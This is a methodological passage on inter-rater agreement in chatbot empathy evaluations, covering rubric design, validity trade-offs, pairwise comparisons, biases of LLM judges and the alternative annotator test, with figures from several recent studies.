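Clear rubrics can produce high agreement, and AI judges often agree closely with one another. Direct comparisons raise agreement less reliably. But any of these methods can change what the raters measure, so a higher kappa isn't always an improvement.

### Clearer rubrics

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied what they call goal displacement, where a chatbot offers comfort instead of the help a user asked for. They wrote 230 requests for advice, collected 4,134 responses from 18 models, and each scored every response from 0 to 3 on three qualities. Two outside raters recruited online scored 191 of them. The kappas below have quadratic weights.

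| Quality | What a high score means | Kappa, the two authors | Kappa, the two outside raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal fidelity | The response gives usable help with the user's stated goal | 0.908 | 0.888 |
| Feasibility acknowledgment | The advice allows for a fact that rules out the obvious answer | 0.909 | 0.891 |
| Displacement severity | Comfort has crowded out the help | 0.756 | 0.786 |

The outside raters' figures are better evidence for the rubric, because two people who wrote a rubric together will probably agree on how to apply it. The outsiders had only the scoring guide, four worked examples and a comprehension check. Ariel and Laban refined the rubric before the main scoring but don't report kappas from before that, so we don't know how much the changes helped.

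They do describe two disagreements that led to new rules. One concerned advice that ignored a medical constraint, such as a training plan that doesn't account for the user's diabetes. The author with clinical training gave it a 0 for goal fidelity because following it could cause harm. The other author, a behavioural scientist, gave it a 2 because it contained practical steps. They then agreed that such advice could score at most 1, which brought their scores to 0 and 1. The rule reduced the disagreement by ruling out a 2, whether or not the second author's opinion of the plan had changed.

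The other disagreement was over how much of a response was just encouragement. Under the original test for displacement, raters delete the purely supportive sentences in their heads and judge whether a complete answer remains. One author gave the response a 3 and the other a 1, partly because they disagreed about whether a sentence praising the user's courage was purely supportive. They added percentages to the guide, so that a response scores 0 if more than 80% of its sentences remain and 3 if fewer than 30% do. Both then gave the response a 2.

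Percentages are easier to agree on, but they don't always give the same score as the original test. If a response has eight comforting sentences and two that fully answer the question, deleting the comforting ones leaves only 20% of it, so it gets a 3. Under the original test it would get a 0 or a 1, because the two remaining sentences are a complete answer.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) used narrower questions in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They adapted 16 published descriptions of patients with psychosis into messages to a chatbot and collected replies from four models. Two raters without clinical training answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, including whether it validated the user's delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional help. The researchers had developed the questions with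 clinicians, tested them on three other messages, and reworded the questions with poor agreement.

Cohen's kappa was 0.80, which counts as "substantial". That figure pools all seven questions, however, which may have inflated it.

The same reply can do well on one of these rubrics and badly on the other. Suppose a chatbot answers someone with delusions with only "Please see a mental health professional." The reply passes all seven of Reese and colleagues' criteria, which count any other advice as a fault. On Ariel and Laban's rubric, a bare referral scores only 1 out of 3 for goal fidelity, except in emergencies. Neither rubric would penalise the reply for being cold. The rubrics are for different situations, and each may be right for its own. But raters could apply either one consistently, so high agreement can't show which is appropriate.

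A rubric may also fail to raise agreement if raters interpret its standard differently. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study spent 90 minutes on their rubric and still disagreed widely.

### The trade-off between agreement and validity

Narrow criteria raise agreement by leaving raters less to interpret, but they can leave out part of what people mean by empathy. For example, a chatbot can meet the criterion "names the user's feeling" in every reply and still seem mechanical.

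How well a set of scores tracks the quality we care about depends both on what the question leaves out and on how much error the ratings contain:

correlation with the quality = correlation if there were no rating error × √reliability of the average

Suppose that without rating error, a broad question about empathy would correlate at 0.9 with how empathetic patients find the responses, and a narrow checklist at 0.6. Suppose also that one rater's reliability is 0.3 for the broad question and 0.8 for the checklist. Combining this formula with the Spearman–Brown formula gives:

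| Raters | Broad question | Narrow checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The checklist is slightly better with one rater, but the broad question is much better with five. Adding raters reduces random error but doesn't capture what the checklist leaves out. Researchers who have several raters may therefore do better with the broad question, even though its kappa is lower.

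The 0.9 and 0.6 are invented, and researchers seldom know the real values, but they can get some idea by also asking people for an overall judgment. Ariel and Laban asked their outside raters how helpful each response was, and these ratings correlated at only 0.42 with the authors' scores for goal fidelity. Some of the shortfall must be random error in the helpfulness ratings, but people probably also value things that the rubric excludes, as in its instruction "You are scoring helpfulness, not bedside manner."

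The displacement scores did better on a similar check. The outside raters also answered a plain question about whether the chatbot had put being nice ahead of being useful, and their answers correlated at 0.67 and 0.62 with whether a response counted as displaced. However, these raters could see the rubric, which may have influenced their answers.

### Choosing between two responses

Instead of scoring responses one at a time, raters can choose the better of two. This removes rater severity, because a rater who takes a point off everything takes it off both responses:

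score for A − score for B = difference in quality + difference in how much they suit the rater's taste + difference in random error

Direct comparison also removes differences in how widely raters spread their scores, since only the order matters. Raters' tastes still differ, so one who values brevity and another who values reassurance will choose different responses however the researchers ask.

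Choices also discard the size of a difference, so agreement can be low just because the responses are similar.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on both choices and yes-or-no questions. Eleven people had 200 conversations with chatbots and annotated each turn. They compared the original reply, an AI-written alternative and one they had written themselves. They also answered yes-or-no questions about what they would have wanted from the reply, such as whether it should have validated their feelings.

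In a pilot, three annotators tried to predict the participants' answers for seven of the conversations. The table shows how often the annotators agreed with one another, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Annotators | Choosing the better reply | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 61.2% (0.21) | 76.4% (0.44) |
| 1 and 3 | 49.1% (−0.02) | 70.9% (0.38) |
| 2 and 3 | 62.6% (0.23) | 76.6% (0.51) |

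Agreement was clearly lower for the direct comparisons, so they don't automatically raise kappa. But the questions also differed in content, so the format may not explain the gap. In some comparisons, annotators chose which reply showed a better understanding of how the participant felt, while many of the yes-or-no questions were about specific behaviour. The annotators were also predicting someone else's preferences rather than giving their own.

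Lubrano and colleagues attribute the low kappas to real disagreement about preferences, but inconsistency may also have contributed. One annotator happened to be the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person matched 60% of their earlier choices and 80.5% of their earlier yes-or-no answers. This is weak evidence because it comes from one conversation, but nobody can reliably predict a person's preferences if that person's own choices change.

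The kappa for choices also depends on how researchers label them. In the ten-response example, suppose A1 and B1 answer the same question, as do A2 and B2, and so on. Going by their scores, the four raters would choose System A's response in 19 of 20 cases. In the remaining case, Rater 4 gave A4 and B4 the same score. If Rater 4 picks B4, pairs of raters agree 90% of the time.

If we record each choice as "System A" or "System B", chance agreement is 90.5% and Fleiss' kappa is −0.05. If we instead shuffle which response appears on the left and record "left" or "right", the same choices give chance agreement of about 50% and a kappa of about 0.8. With system labels, a panel's unanimous preference for one system doesn't raise kappa, because the formula counts that shared preference as chance agreement.

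### AI judges

Many researchers now have language models score responses, which is much cheaper than paying experts. Models can do this well. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, they agreed with the experts' ratings of empathy about as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people. A researcher can get a kappa near 1 by running the same model twice with its randomness turned off, which shows only that its output is repeatable. Different models may also share biases because their developers train them on similar text and similar human feedback. If they all overrate long or effusive answers, they will agree on inaccurate ratings.

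Ariel and Laban had two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, score all 4,134 responses. For goal fidelity, weighted kappa was 0.795 between the two models and 0.888 between the two outside raters, who scored a smaller sample. But kappa between the models' average and the outside raters' average was only 0.591 for goal fidelity and 0.493 for displacement severity. The people and the models were each fairly consistent, but they were partly responding to different things.

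Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes. Reese and colleagues tested three models against the answers their two human raters had settled on together. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. The vote's agreement with the human answers was almost perfect on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (0.97) but poor on whether it embellished a delusion (0.34), which is harder to identify from particular words.

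*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. Three experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges scored replies from nine models to 1,000 mental health messages, using seven five-point scales. All four AI judges gave higher empathy scores than the experts, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on average.

The judges raised some models' scores more than others, which changed the comparisons between models. A lenient human rater who added the same amount to every score would leave those comparisons unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave GPT-4o 4.95 for empathy, compared with the experts' 4.60, but gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 4.78, compared with their 3.82. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.78 points to 0.17, partly because GPT-4o's score had little room to rise on a scale that ends at 5.

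The judges also agreed with one another on a result that contradicts the experts. These are the average scores over all seven qualities:

| Rated by | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.54 | 4.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.71 | 4.78 |
| GPT-4o | 4.84 | 4.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.77 | 4.85 |
| o4-mini | 4.63 | 4.70 |

All four AI judges scored Haiku above Llama, though only by 0.03 to 0.08 points, while the experts preferred Llama by 0.36. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might favour Haiku because it is also a Claude model, but the other three judges come from OpenAI and Google. The experts could be the biased group, but either way, the AI judges' agreement does not amount to four independent pieces of evidence.

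Badawi and colleagues report high ICCs for empathy between the judges and the experts, from 0.84 to 0.91 after setting aside differences in leniency. But they first averaged each chatbot's scores over the 1,000 messages, so these ICCs measure how similarly the judges and experts rate nine chatbots, not whether a judge can tell which of two replies to one message is more empathetic. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only nine chatbots. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.91 runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

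A judge that does well on one kind of question may also do badly on another, so researchers need to check it on the task they will use it for. Lubrano and colleagues asked 11 models to predict their participants' answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which reply a participant preferred (65% correct, where guessing would give 50%) and the worst at the yes-or-no questions about what the participant wanted (77% correct).

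### Low human agreement and the alternative annotator test

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by its agreement with people, which is hard to interpret when people disagree with one another. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of a huge panel could not predict one rater's random errors, so its correlation with that rater could be no higher than the square root of single-rater reliability. If reliability is 0.20, about what the three psychiatrists had when rating empathy, the limit is about 0.45.

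Two experts who each had a correlation of only 0.45 with the judge would have a correlation of about 0.20 with each other. The judge would seem to outperform the experts just because it has no random error of its own.

When human agreement is low, a bad judge can also easily agree with people better than they agree with each other. Suppose half of the raters' agreement comes from a shared preference for longer answers. A program that only counts words would then have a correlation of 0.32 with each rater (the square root of 0.10), higher than the 0.20 correlation between raters.

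Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a more careful comparison. It asks whether a model could replace one member of a human panel, and needs at least three people:

1. Leave out one person, and compare both that person's scores and the model's with the scores of everybody else.
2. Count how often the model is at least as close to the others as the person is, and how often the person is at least as close as the model.
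3. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for each person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

This test is fairer than comparing a model with a panel's average and people with each other one at a time, because it measures the model and the person against the same target. But it still uses human disagreement as its standard, so it is easier to pass when the panel is divided.

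In the ten-response example, a judge that never reads the responses can easily come close to the other raters by giving every System A response a 4 and every System B response a 3. Here, "close" means matching the scores of as many of the other three raters as possible.

| Person left out | Judge at least as close | Person at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Rater 2 | 80% | 90% |
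| Rater 3 | 80% | 90% |
| Rater 4 | 90% | 70% |

Ten responses are too few for a firm result, but this judge would pass if the same pattern held across 100. It clearly beats Raters 1 and 4, the most severe and most lenient raters, who are half of the panel. But it couldn't find System A's worst answer, and it would keep giving System A a 4 even if a new version were much worse.

Running the test separately within each system wouldn't expose this judge, because always giving System A a 4 and System B a 3 is a safe guess. Researchers would also need to check whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores for responses from the same system. This judge would fail that check because it gives every response from a system the same score.
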